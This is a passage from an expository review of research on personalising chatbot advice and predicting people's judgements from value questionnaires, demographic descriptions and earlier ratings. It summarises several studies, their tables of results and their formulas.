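They then select the two values with the highest products. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to accept a promotion. She would have to stop organising her family's religious festivals and would have less time for the refugee charity where she volunteers. Achievement and tradition are central to the request, and universalism (here, concern for all people) is partly involved.

| Value | Her score, u | Relevance, r | Product, s |
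|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Tradition | −0.4 | 1 | −0.40 |
| Achievement | +0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

The method selects achievement and universalism. Universalism is her highest priority, but achievement comes first because it is more relevant to the question. The chatbot's instructions then list both as values she holds strongly and tradition as a lower priority. The same request from a user who scored high on tradition and low on achievement would lead to different instructions.

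Multiplication works less well with negative scores. A value with a score of −0.8 and a relevance of 0.5 gets −0.4, while one with a score of −0.5 and a relevance of 1 gets −0.5. The first ranks higher even though it is both less important to the user and less relevant to the question. This affects the selection only when fewer than two relevant values have positive scores. A chatbot could then treat a value as a strong priority even though the user rates it below average.

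### What Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested

The value scores came from 959 people in a nationally representative US sample. Many had similar profiles, so the researchers selected 152 people whose profiles differed as much as possible, eight for each value that could rank highest. This tests the method on a wide range of people, but the average result doesn't describe the US population, because unusual profiles are overrepresented.

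Language models wrote and checked 1,501 requests for advice, each built around a conflict between two values from different groups. In one, a sports brand wants to stage a water-sports show in a coastal town's bay, and the person who plans the town's summer events asks how to decide. The show could make teenagers more active, but it might damage recovering seagrass beside a sandbar where terns roost. The final evaluation used 132 requests that were not used in training. Combining these with 152 profiles gave 20,064 answers for each method of personalisation.

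The main experiments used a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In one baseline, the model received no information about the user. In another it received the user's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity, and in a third it received all 19 value scores expressed in words. The other methods used only the selected values, and two of them also changed the model itself. One of these, activation steering, adds a pattern associated with a value to the model's internal activity while it writes. The other trains a small set of extra weights for each value, using pairs of answers in which one expresses the value and the other doesn't.

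A second language model rated the values expressed in each answer. The researchers ranked the values by these ratings and compared that ranking with the order of the user's own scores, counting only values relevant to the request. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. Another language model judged whether the reasoning in each answer supported its advice.

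| What the model was given | Match with the user's value order | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and extra training | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographics added almost nothing, but the comparison was slightly biased against them. The instructions for the value-based methods required advice consistent with the user's values, while the demographic instructions only called for tailoring the answer where relevant. The prompting methods ranked in the same order with a larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

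Poole and Jahanbakhsh say the selected values work better than the full profile because they are more focused and because they contrast high priorities with low ones. A further test suggests that the contrast matters more. When they removed the lower priorities from the instructions, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as with the full profile. This test used half as many answers, but it gives little reason to think that naming only a user's top two relevant values is enough.

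The match also varied with users' priorities and was poorest for people who put self-enhancement values such as dominance or resources first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models resist these values because their training favours caring and cautious answers. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they instructed ten models to express or reject particular values. Two of the models, Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, hardly changed on caring values such as benevolence even when instructed to reject them strongly. A personalised chatbot may therefore suit some users less well even when it has their correct scores.

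Human readers noticed a much smaller change than these correlations might suggest. In a separate check, 51 people rated the values expressed in answers. Selecting values raised their ratings of the target values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale, while ratings of other values stayed about the same. The language model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.48. Prompting alone therefore moves answers in the intended direction, but readers can barely see the difference. The check did not cover the two stronger methods.

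### From expressed values to predicted choices

Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured the values expressed in the answers, not users' ratings of them, and say they did not aim to predict users' choices. So none of these results shows that users liked the advice. Users may prefer an answer that doesn't match their values. For example, someone who values achievement highly might ask for advice because she suspects that she works too much, and she might prefer to be told so.

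To turn value scores into predicted judgements, a researcher could put them into the Bradley-Terry model. If e_v(x) is how strongly reply x expresses value v, a simple personalised score would be

s(x, r) = β Σ u_v(r) · e_v(x),

where u_v(r) is the importance of value v to rater r, and β is how strongly values affect choices. The researcher would have to estimate β from real choices, and it might turn out to be close to zero if people mostly choose replies for their tone or length. Centring is useful here. Because the u scores add up to zero, a reply gains nothing by expressing every value equally strongly.

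The earlier example of the grieving user shows what value scores could add to a fact such as religion. Suppose the churchgoer and the chaplain both score +1.0 for tradition, but the churchgoer scores −0.2 for tolerance and the chaplain +1.5. Suppose also that the religious reply expresses only tradition, and that the secular reply, which leaves room for any belief, expresses only tolerance. The religious reply's score minus the secular reply's is then 1.2 for the churchgoer and −0.5 for the chaplain. With β set to 1, the churchgoer has a 77% chance of choosing the religious reply and the chaplain a 38% chance, so the model predicts both choices correctly.

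This works only if the labeller sees tolerance in the secular reply. A labeller might reasonably decide that a sentence about healing taking time expresses no particular value. The score difference is then 1.0 for both people, and the model gives each a 73% chance of choosing the religious reply.

Kim and colleagues tested predictions of actual answers, but for groups rather than individuals. They built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from the groups' answers in 5% of the OpinionQA survey data, then asked language models to predict each group's most common answers. Compared with giving only the group's name, giving a profile of Schwartz values raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 58.6% for one model, from 53.2% to 57.8% for another and from 57.5% to 58.2% for a third. The gains were uneven. Phi-4 improved from 44.5% to 58.9% on religious groups but got slightly worse on income groups.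 Models given only a group's name also lacked the survey answers used to build the profiles, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data and not from describing it in terms of values.

### Readers see different values in the same text

The formula s = u × r lets the importance of values vary from person to person but uses the same relevance labels for everyone. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would agree on such labels. They had 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts from the social network X on the 19 values, from 0 to 6. The final dataset covered 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters each. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for all people and not tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble when judging others, while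 others saw much less humility in it.

The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20. This measure can understate agreement. If one person sees only caring in a post and another sees only dependability, the correlation is slightly negative, even though the two values are neighbours in the circle. But the participants had completed training and passed a test of their understanding, so unfamiliarity with the definitions probably doesn't explain all the disagreement.

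An unmodified GPT-4o model agreed with individuals even less than they agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.17. Poole and Jahanbakhsh defend machine labelling by citing evidence that language models agree with the human consensus better than individual annotators do. Both results can hold, because a model can match the consensus without reproducing what a particular reader sees.

Epstein and colleagues then tried to predict individual readings. They first trained GPT-4o on average ratings of posts that people largely agreed about, which raised its correlation with individuals to 0.29. Next they added each person's answers to 25 calibration questions about how strongly a particular post expressed a particular value, chosen because they had divided people in a pilot. Adding these answers raised the correlation to 0.33. The personalised model agreed with people better than other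 people did, but about three-quarters of the improvement over the original GPT-4o came from learning the average reading, and only a quarter came from information about the individual.

For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and dominance, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. If so, the rater affects both u and r in u × r, and shared labels do not capture the effect on relevance. Poole and Jahanbakhsh accept this limitation and propose personalising relevance as well.

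The problem is worst for values that are hard to measure in both people and texts. Humility was one of the two values readers disagreed about most, with individuals differing from the average of the others by 1.6 points. It also had the lowest reliability in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, at 0.59, which is usually interpreted to mean that about 40% of the variation in people's humility scores was random error.

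In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which values a person would see in a text from what else that person noticed in it. Five annotators labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (SEAT) of 50 comments from a Dutch municipality's survey on energy policy, as well as the values each comment expressed. Their agreement on values was almost exactly at chance level (kappa = 0.01).

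Without information about the annotator, a small Llama model had an average F1 score of 0.22 for predicting the values each person had marked. F1 combines the share of predicted values that are correct with the share of marked values that the model finds, and its maximum is 1. Given all four kinds of annotation for the comment and nine similar ones, the model scored 0.35. Its score improved for all five annotators, but using only one kind of annotation gave no overall benefit. Five people and 50 comments are too few to show how well the method works in general. It is also impractical for new texts, because the person has to annotate each text in four other ways before the model can predict which values they see in it.

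### Letting the list grow

A fixed list may also lack the value that decides a case. The chaplain preferred the secular reply on the grounds that nobody should presume a stranger's religion. Tolerance is close to this but not quite the same. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) takes a more open-ended approach, with a model, Kaleido, that generates the values, rights and duties relevant to a particular situation, and ValuePrism, a dataset of them. For the grieving user, such a model could generate a duty to comfort and a right to mourn in one's own way.

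This may describe the situation better, but it makes people harder to compare. A person who has completed Schwartz's questionnaire has a tradition score that can be used with any text, but has no score for a duty that a model has just generated. Kim and colleagues made a reusable list by generating candidates with Kaleido and then editing them by hand. The list has 142 values, 158 duties and 107 rights. With three questions for each, as in Schwartz's questionnaire, scoring one person on the full list would take 1,221 questions.

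Another problem is that two people may give a value the same score but mean different things by it. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, address this with a formal model in which broad values branch into more specific ones, ending in conditions that a computer can check. Each value or condition can have an importance score, which ranges from −1 to 1 in their examples, and a broad value's score is the average of its branches' scores.

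The main example comes from an app through which people ask others for help. A group of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, meaning that nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. A group supporting older people rejected this definition because the older people would mostly receive help. This group defined fairness as sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. A questionnaire that measured only how important fairness was to each group might have given both the same score.

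The model makes such differences explicit, but it needs conditions that a computer can check. An app can count requests for help, but it is much less clear what it should count to decide whether a condolence message is tolerant. Averaging can also hide a conflict. If a community gives one meaning of fairness an importance of 1 and another −1, fairness as a whole averages to 0, as though the community didn't care about it.

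### General priorities and particular relationships

A questionnaire measures a person's values in general, but the same person may show different priorities in different relationships. A woman might defend her own judgement to a colleague but defer to her mother on the same question. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) looked for such differences in 79 chat histories from 18 participants. Their system used a language model to rate the participant's side of each conversation on Schwartz's original ten values, and built a separate profile for each relationship.

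Using these profiles, a classifier could match new conversations to the right relationship with twice the odds of random guessing. For someone with four relationships, that would mean being right about 40% of the time instead of 25%. The inferred differences also matched those participants had described before seeing the results. However, conversations with an academic advisor tend to be about work, so some of the differences may reflect the topic rather than how the person behaves with the advisor.

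Questionnaire scores could still be accurate despite these findings. In Schwartz's theory, a value affects behaviour when the situation makes it relevant, and the questionnaire measures a person's general priorities across situations. Koo and colleagues describe those priorities as relatively stable over time. For a chatbot that advises the same person about work one day and family the next, a general profile may well be a better starting point than a record of how they spoke to a single colleague. The relevance labels can then adapt the profile to the request, but they don't indicate whether the user is about to discuss the answer with her mother or her manager.

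Scores on a fixed list are also easier to compare than written value profiles, which may mention tradition for one person and leave it out for another. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested the revised questionnaire on 53,472 people in 32 language versions. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of the groups.

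The same score may mean different things in different countries, even if the questionnaire measures values reliably within each one. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that earlier studies using an older, 21-question version had to merge some neighbouring values, leaving seven, and still couldn't establish that national averages were comparable. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that results from China have been inconsistent too. Comparisons between people who took the questionnaire in the same language and country are therefore more reliable than comparisons between countries.

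The strongest argument for value scores may be that people can inspect them. A user who sees a score of −0.4 for tradition can check the three answers behind it and change them if they are wrong. She can also see that the chatbot recommended the promotion partly because it treated tradition as a low priority. But the scores would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate her, since they show which arguments are likely to appeal to her. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore call for informed consent that users can withdraw, and suggest telling users when a chatbot has tailored an answer to their values.

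## Predicting judgements from demographic descriptions

A values questionnaire can require 57 answers, whereas people can give their age, gender and education in seconds. Most of the rating datasets described above already record such facts. Researchers usually use these facts for demographic prompting, where they describe a rater to a language model and ask how that person would judge a text. When the description also covers attitudes or habits, researchers often call the method persona prompting.

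*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that typically give the model a person's race, age, gender and level of education, show it a Reddit comment and offer five answers from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". The answer the model picks is the prediction. Researchers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on real ratings, with a description of the rater beside each text. The model can then learn from the raters in the dataset, whereas prompting alone relies on what it has already learned about social groups.

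### Group averages and individual predictions

Suppose that 45% of people who attend religious services would pick the religious reply to the grieving user, compared with 25% of everyone else, and that the two groups are equally large. The 20-point gap would be a clear finding in a survey, but it would not change the best guess for any one person, because most people in both groups prefer the secular reply. That guess is right 65% of the time whether or not the model has data on attendance.

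The predicted probabilities do improve a little. In the table, squared error is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a religious choice counted as 1 and a secular one as 0.

| Measure | Group unknown | Group known |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for one person | 65% | 65% |
| Log loss for one person | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Squared error for one person | 0.228 | 0.218 |
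| Squared error for the average of 100 people from one group | 0.012 | 0.002 |

Knowing the group removes about 4% of the squared error for one person, but over 80% of it for the average of 100 people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain this with a formula. The expected squared error in predicting the average of n people is

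(error in the expected average)² + σ²/n,

where σ² is the variation between people that the description leaves unexplained. Demographic information can reduce only the error in the expected average. For one person in the example, σ² is about 0.22 and hides an improvement of 0.01. For 100 people, σ²/n is only 0.002. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) suggests that this difference between predicting individuals and predicting group averages may explain why studies of demographic prompting disagree.

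Accuracy also depends on the shares themselves, not just the gap between them. If the shares were 60% and 40%, knowing a person's group would raise the model's accuracy from 50% to 60%.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in three datasets where many people had judged whether the same texts were offensive. Across nine prompted models, average accuracy in predicting individuals' judgements (balanced so that offensive and inoffensive labels count equally) was 58.7% without demographics and 58.9% with them. Adding demographics reduced the squared error in predicting group averages by about an eighth. Two people from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, and no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text. The 20-point gap in the invented example gives similar figures: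 a 4-point difference in agreement and 4.4% of the variation explained.

Some of the improvement for groups may have little to do with knowledge of the groups. Without a profile, the models estimated that fewer than a tenth of people would be offended by 37% of the texts, when this was true of only 17% of the texts. Adding a profile reduced the 37% to 27%. Since the estimate was about people in general, it shouldn't depend on who the rater is. The profile therefore seems to have worked partly by leading the models to allow for disagreement between people. A comparison with randomly assigned profiles would show how large this effect is.

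### New texts and new raters

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could do better. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States gave 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts. The raters judged how intimate or how positive a tweet was, how offensive a Reddit comment was, how polite an email was, or whether a chatbot conversation was safe (the DICES data).

The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text. The other three also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary number that identified the rater, or both. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds.

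They also split the data into training and test sets in two ways. One split tested the model on new texts, rated by people whose other ratings were in the training data. The other tested it on new raters, though the training data might have included other people's ratings of the same texts. The table compares each version with one that received only the text.

| Information about the rater | New texts, known raters | New raters |
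|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Small improvement | Almost none |
| Identifier | Much larger improvement | Almost none |
| Both | About the same as the identifier alone | Almost none |

An identifier can't help the model predict a new rater's judgements, because the model has never seen that identifier before. Demographic attributes should have helped if the model had learned how groups such as older people or graduates tend to judge emails. They had appeared to help with known raters because they often identified the individual rater.

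The intimacy data, for example, include sixteen White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education or less. If he rates most tweets as impersonal, the model can learn to link low ratings with his combination of attributes, which identifies him individually. It can't learn each of the sixteen women's rating habits this way, because their attributes are the same. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this and found that attributes improved predictions most for people with unique profiles, and didn't consistently improve them for people with the most common profiles.

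A test on new texts from known raters can therefore make demographics look useful even when they would barely improve predictions for a new user. This result doesn't prove that no model could learn from demographics. For three of the five tasks, the model tested on new raters had trained on fewer than 200 others, which is a small number for learning how age, race, gender and education combine. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein that found the opposite. In that study, adding demographics to the text improved predictions, and adding identifiers made them worse. Nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

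### How much demographics can explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, had already estimated how much there was to learn. They used a regression that splits each rating into three parts:

rating = level for the text + effects of the rater's characteristics + remainder.

The level for the text accounts for some texts being more offensive, or more polite, than others. The researchers then calculated how much of all the variation in the ratings was explained by the raters' characteristics (R²). Across ten datasets, this share ranged from 0.5% to 10.6%. The highest figure came from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, where the characteristics included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. In every dataset, differences between texts explained more of the variation than differences between raters, and 25% to 70% of the variation remained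 unexplained.

These estimates may be too low, because the regression only adds up the effect of each characteristic. It would miss a case in which LGBTQ+ raters judge homophobic comments more harshly than others but judge everything else the same way.

Hu and Collier then gave six language models the raters' characteristics. The models' agreement with individual raters (kappa) changed by between −0.01 and +0.04 on average, depending on the dataset. On one toxicity dataset, GPT-4's predictions got worse, with R² falling from 0.16 to 0.12. On another, Llama-2-70b's R² rose from 0.17 to 0.40. The raters' characteristics explained only 3% of the variation in that dataset, so most of the improvement can't have come from knowing about the raters. The longer prompt may have helped the model use the rating scale.

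To separate the effect of the model's ability from that of the available information, the researchers used a US election survey. They asked models to predict 600 people's answers to 21 questions. Some answers depended strongly on personal characteristics and others hardly at all. The best model captured about 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variation in answers, as it does for most rating datasets, the model often captured almost none. A lack of information therefore seems to limit predictions more than the model's ability to use the information it has.

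Studies from 2026 give little reason to expect larger models to change this. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on three of the tasks that Orlikowski and colleagues used. Among the models trained to follow instructions, larger ones matched human ratings much better overall. But across all 23 models, size had almost no correlation (0.016) with how much a demographic profile helped.

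Adding more facts about the rater doesn't reliably help either. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available attributes with five smaller models. Agreement with raters usually peaked at one to three attributes and fell when the prompt included all of them. The comparison somewhat favours small sets because they report the best combination of each size. With eight attributes, there are 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so sets of three have more chances to score well by luck. But some of the losses are probably too large to be luck. Adding race alone lowered one model's agreement on politeness from 0.35 to 0.25.

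### Stereotyping and flattening

A prompted model can exaggerate the differences between groups, which is stereotyping, and shrink the differences within them, which is flattening. A model that always gives a group's most likely answer can do both. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would choose the religious reply, such a model predicts that reply for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The predicted gap between the groups is 100 points instead of 20, and the predictions show no disagreement within either group.

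Occhipinti and colleagues measured stereotyping by comparing how much a profile changed the model's rating with how much the group's actual average rating differed from the overall average. The table shows results for instruction-tuned models on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
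| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The profiles exaggerated the differences for Black and White raters, produced a difference for women where almost none existed, and moved the politeness ratings for Asian raters in the wrong direction.

The researchers also compared whole distributions of ratings, because different distributions can have the same average. They calculated how far probability would have to move along the five-point scale to turn the model's distribution into the group's, and converted this to a similarity score from 0 to 1. If a model puts all its probability on the middle rating while half the group chooses the rating below and half the rating above, the averages match but the similarity is 0.75. For offensiveness, asking a model to answer as a Black rater reduced its similarity to Black raters by 0.074 compared with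 giving it no profile.

On politeness, adding a profile often made the models' ratings more similar to the group's, but mainly because profiles tended to raise the ratings. Without a profile, the models rated emails 0.38 on average, while people rated them 0.58, so higher ratings were closer to almost everyone's. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that a model captures anything specific to the group in the prompt.

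*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how models adapt to users from different cultures, focusing on flattening. The researchers gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 participants in the World Values Survey and asked for answers to 55 of its questions. For five models, including GPT-5.1, the profiles increased the average correlation with the participants' real answers by between 0.03 and 0.27. But the models' answers were often closer to the centre of the participant's demographic group than the participant's own answers were. This happened for 81% of participants with GPT-5.1 and up to 83% with the other models. Replacing a participant's answers with another group member's would give about 50%.

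A model can have a high rate without predicting badly. If it is given only someone's group, it minimises squared error by predicting the group's average, which is closer to the centre than almost any real person's judgement. These predictions mislead when a developer takes one for the user's own opinion, or treats a collection of them as a realistic sample of people. Exaggerated differences between groups are harder to justify, and the researchers found them in five of the seven models.

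Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with simulated conversations in which a user with the same characteristics asked for career or investment advice. The average share of participants whose predicted answers were pulled towards their group's centre fell from 66% to 44%. However, the correlation between predicted and real answers also fell in five of the seven models, so moving predictions away from the group's centre didn't necessarily bring them closer to the individual's real answers.

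Prompt wording may also help. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* that using an interview format, or a name that hints at a group, can reduce stereotyping.

A model may also give nearly the same answer whatever profile it receives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models to play respondents of different ages, genders and student status. Each respondent judged a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. A difference of almost 16 years in the respondent's age changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. The published human data contain no individual demographics, so it is unknown whether real people's ratings differ more with age.

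The models' average ratings of the doctor's character rose and fell across the four versions of the story much as people's did, but their ratings of the doctor's motives did not. People rated the doctor as no more eager to help others after reporting the fraud than after staying silent, while all five models rated this motive higher after a report, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. A simulated respondent can therefore give a realistic moral rating but also give reasons that real respondents would not.

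### When demographic data are useful

Demographic and political characteristics predict people's answers to some questions much better than others. In Hu and Collier's analysis, personal characteristics explained 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 US presidential election, far more than in any of the rating datasets. These characteristics included political attitudes and behaviour, so the figure doesn't show that age and race alone predict votes. But it does suggest that political affiliation would help predict how people judge an AI answer that takes sides on a party-political issue. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found a smaller benefit for toxicity ratings. Including political affiliation and LGBTQ+ status in the prompt raised one model's agreement with raters from 0.28 to 0.32.

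If a user has not yet rated anything, even a weak prediction from demographics may be better than none, as long as the model assigns it suitably low confidence. Once the user has rated some outputs, those ratings usually predict their judgements better than demographics do.

Developers also need demographic data to find out which groups a model serves badly. Occhipinti and colleagues found that, without a profile, all the instruction-tuned models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters better than less educated ones. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared content-moderation models with raters from several world regions. In comparisons based on three of its four datasets, the models were consistently least similar to men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most similar to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

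A developer who recorded only the ratings could not have found these gaps. Finding them doesn't require a model to guess anyone's opinion from their demographics, because the raters have already given their own opinions. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore advise against using demographic prompts instead of recruiting raters from the relevant groups.

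## Predicting judgements from a person's earlier ratings

Once someone has rated a few outputs, a value model no longer has to rely on their age or religion. A developer can include the ratings as examples in a language model's prompt and ask how the same person would rate something new. Alternatively, the developer can have a language model summarise the ratings in a written value profile, then predict from the profile alone. The examples preserve every pattern in the ratings, including habits that have little to do with values. A profile is shorter and easier to check, but it is limited to the patterns the language model identified.

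### Earlier ratings as examples

The top two teams in LeWiDi 2025, a competition on predicting disagreement between annotators, both used examples of earlier ratings. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning system. Its prompt contains a description of the task and the annotator, then as many of that annotator's earlier ratings as fit (16 to 35 on average, depending on the dataset), and finally the new text. Sorensen and Choi also trained the model on many such lists of ratings, each from a single person, so that it would learn to adapt to whichever annotator's ratings were in the prompt.

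They then removed parts of the prompt to see which ones affected the predictions. The table shows error rates for irony and inference. For sarcasm and paraphrases, it shows the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's actual rating, as a share of the scale. Lower numbers are better.

| Task | Full prompt | No demographics | Only one earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this reply ironic? | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
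| How sarcastic is this reply? | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| Do these questions mean the same? | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.216 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.270 | 0.268 | 0.321 |

Cutting the examples to one made predictions worse on every task, while removing demographics made little difference. The last two tasks have only four annotators and 50 test items each, so their figures are rough.

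None of these tasks has much to do with values. People's religion or politics should hardly affect whether they think two questions mean the same thing, yet the examples helped most on that task. Models can also learn a person's habits in using the rating scale. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), by the team that came second, reports that one annotator gave many pairs of unrelated questions a 0 where others gave negative ratings. The models copied this habit for that annotator but not for two others who rarely used 0. Good predictions from examples are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned someone's values.

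Ignatev and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing ten examples. One looks for texts that resemble the new text, q, but not each other. It repeatedly adds the text x with the highest value of

0.7 · sim(q, x) − 0.3 · max sim(x, x′),

where sim is a measure of similarity and x′ ranges over the examples already in the prompt. The other method keeps the annotator's usual mix of high and low ratings. Similar texts worked better for irony, and the usual mix tended to give better estimates of how ratings were distributed on the other tasks, but the differences were small.

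The best examples may also depend on the model that makes the prediction. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026), which deals with predicting whether an argument will change someone's view, compared the five records of a person's history that were most useful to each model. Any two models had only about 1.25 of the five in common. The number of examples matters too. For judgements of harmlessness in *PERSONAJUDGE*, one example from the rater being predicted was no better than one from somebody else, but the advantage of using that rater's own examples grew as the researchers added more.

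### From ratings to a profile and back

Sorensen and colleagues tested profiles with two language models. The encoder reads some of a person's ratings and writes the profile. The decoder reads the profile and a new item and gives a probability for each possible rating. Engineers call such a pair an autoencoder because the encoder compresses information that the decoder has to recover.

The researchers instructed the encoder to write a bulleted list of values or beliefs that the rater may have. These should be general enough to apply to other situations, and can be speculative as long as the list is exhaustive. The researchers used three encoders, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and the more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro, and did not train any of them. Training them might have made the profiles more predictive but harder for people to understand. The researchers trained only the decoder, a Gemma 2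 model with 9 billion parameters.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the raters at random into two equal groups, one for training and one for testing.
2. Divide each rater's ratings at random into two parts, with at least two ratings in each. The size of the first part varies, so the decoder has to cope with profiles based on both short and long histories.
3. Have the encoder write a profile from the first part.
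4. Train the decoder to predict the second part for the training raters.
5. Measure how well it predicts the second part for the test raters.

They repeated this with five random divisions of the raters. They also trained separate decoders that received demographics, examples or no information about the rater. The test raters don't appear in the decoder's training data, so it can't succeed by memorising their habits. Orlikowski and colleagues' models did succeed that way, using demographics to recognise known raters.

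### Measuring usable information

Sorensen and colleagues define the usable information in a representation g as a drop in held-out log loss:

usable information = (loss without rater information) − (loss with g).

Suppose the average loss is 1.00 without information about the rater, 0.80 with examples and 0.86 with a profile. The examples then contain 0.20 of usable information and the profile contains 0.14, so the profile keeps 70% of that information. The geometric mean of the probabilities the decoder assigns to the person's actual ratings rises from 37% to 45% with examples and to 42% with the profile.

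The measure counts information as "usable" only if the decoder can use it. A subtle clue in a profile would not count if the decoder were a small model that missed it, even if a human reader would understand it. The result can be negative if the decoder learns to rely on details in the training raters' profiles that don't help predict new people's judgements.

### What the six datasets show

The table gives the usable information in each representation. The profiles come from Gemini, and the examples column uses the largest number of examples tested on each dataset, from 8 to 32.

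| Dataset | Loss without rater information | Demographics | Profile | Examples | Share kept by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.987 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES | 0.668 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 0.852 | none available | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |
| Habermas (opinions in the UK) | 1.838 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 52% |
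| PRISM | 0.684 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 220% |

Examples beat profiles on all four large datasets, and profiles beat demographics everywhere except on OpinionQA. OpinionQA is an exception because its demographics include political ideology, which alone provided 0.091, and party, which provided 0.069. Asking about someone's ideology is close to asking for their opinions. Apart from politics and religion, no single characteristic provided more than 0.004. Demographics and a profile together provided 0.158, as much as 32 examples.

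The "raters" in ValuePrism are single values, rights or duties rather than people. Sorensen and colleagues treated each one as a separate rater that judges actions as moral, immoral or dependent on context. A short text can easily describe such a rater, so the 94% is weak evidence of how well profiles describe people.

The last two rows are too noisy to support firm claims. The 220% for PRISM can't be right, because a profile can't contain more of the examples' information than the examples do. The figure comes from dividing one tiny number by another, when the margins of error on the losses are about as large as the differences. Unfortunately, PRISM is the only one of the six datasets in which people chose between chatbot replies. The stronger results are for survey answers, toxic comments and the safety of conversations.

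The shares also overstate how well the profiles predict ratings. On the three large datasets with human raters, examples removed only 14% to 16% of the original loss, and profiles 11% to 12%. Accuracy on DICES rose from 71.8% without rater information to 75.7% with a profile and 77.0% with examples. Examples further reduce the uncertainty that remains after a profile, so some of it is not random, although Sorensen and colleagues call it irreducible.

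The 71% for DICES is probably too high as well. Although the researchers describe profiles and examples as drawing on the same ratings, their technical notes show that the encoder received the whole first part of a rater's history, which averages about 200 ratings for DICES, while the decoder with examples received at most 16. The profile therefore keeps 71% of what 16 ratings provide, and possibly a smaller share of what 200 would. On OpinionQA, eight examples were as useful as a profile that the encoder wrote from about 36 ratings on average.

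The quality of a profile also depends heavily on which model writes it. On DICES, profiles from the two Gemma encoders led to worse predictions than no information at all. Some consist of phrases such as "Valuing honesty and integrity in communication", which would suit almost anybody. Gemini's profiles were much better there, though on OpinionQA the larger Gemma model's were just as good.

Examples may still outperform profiles partly because they show a person's writing style. On the Habermas data, Sorensen and colleagues also tried to predict the sentences in which people justified their opinions. Examples improved these predictions but profiles did not, perhaps because some people begin every justification with the same phrase. Alternatively, the decoder may have had too little training, since the dataset is small.

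### Grouping raters by profile

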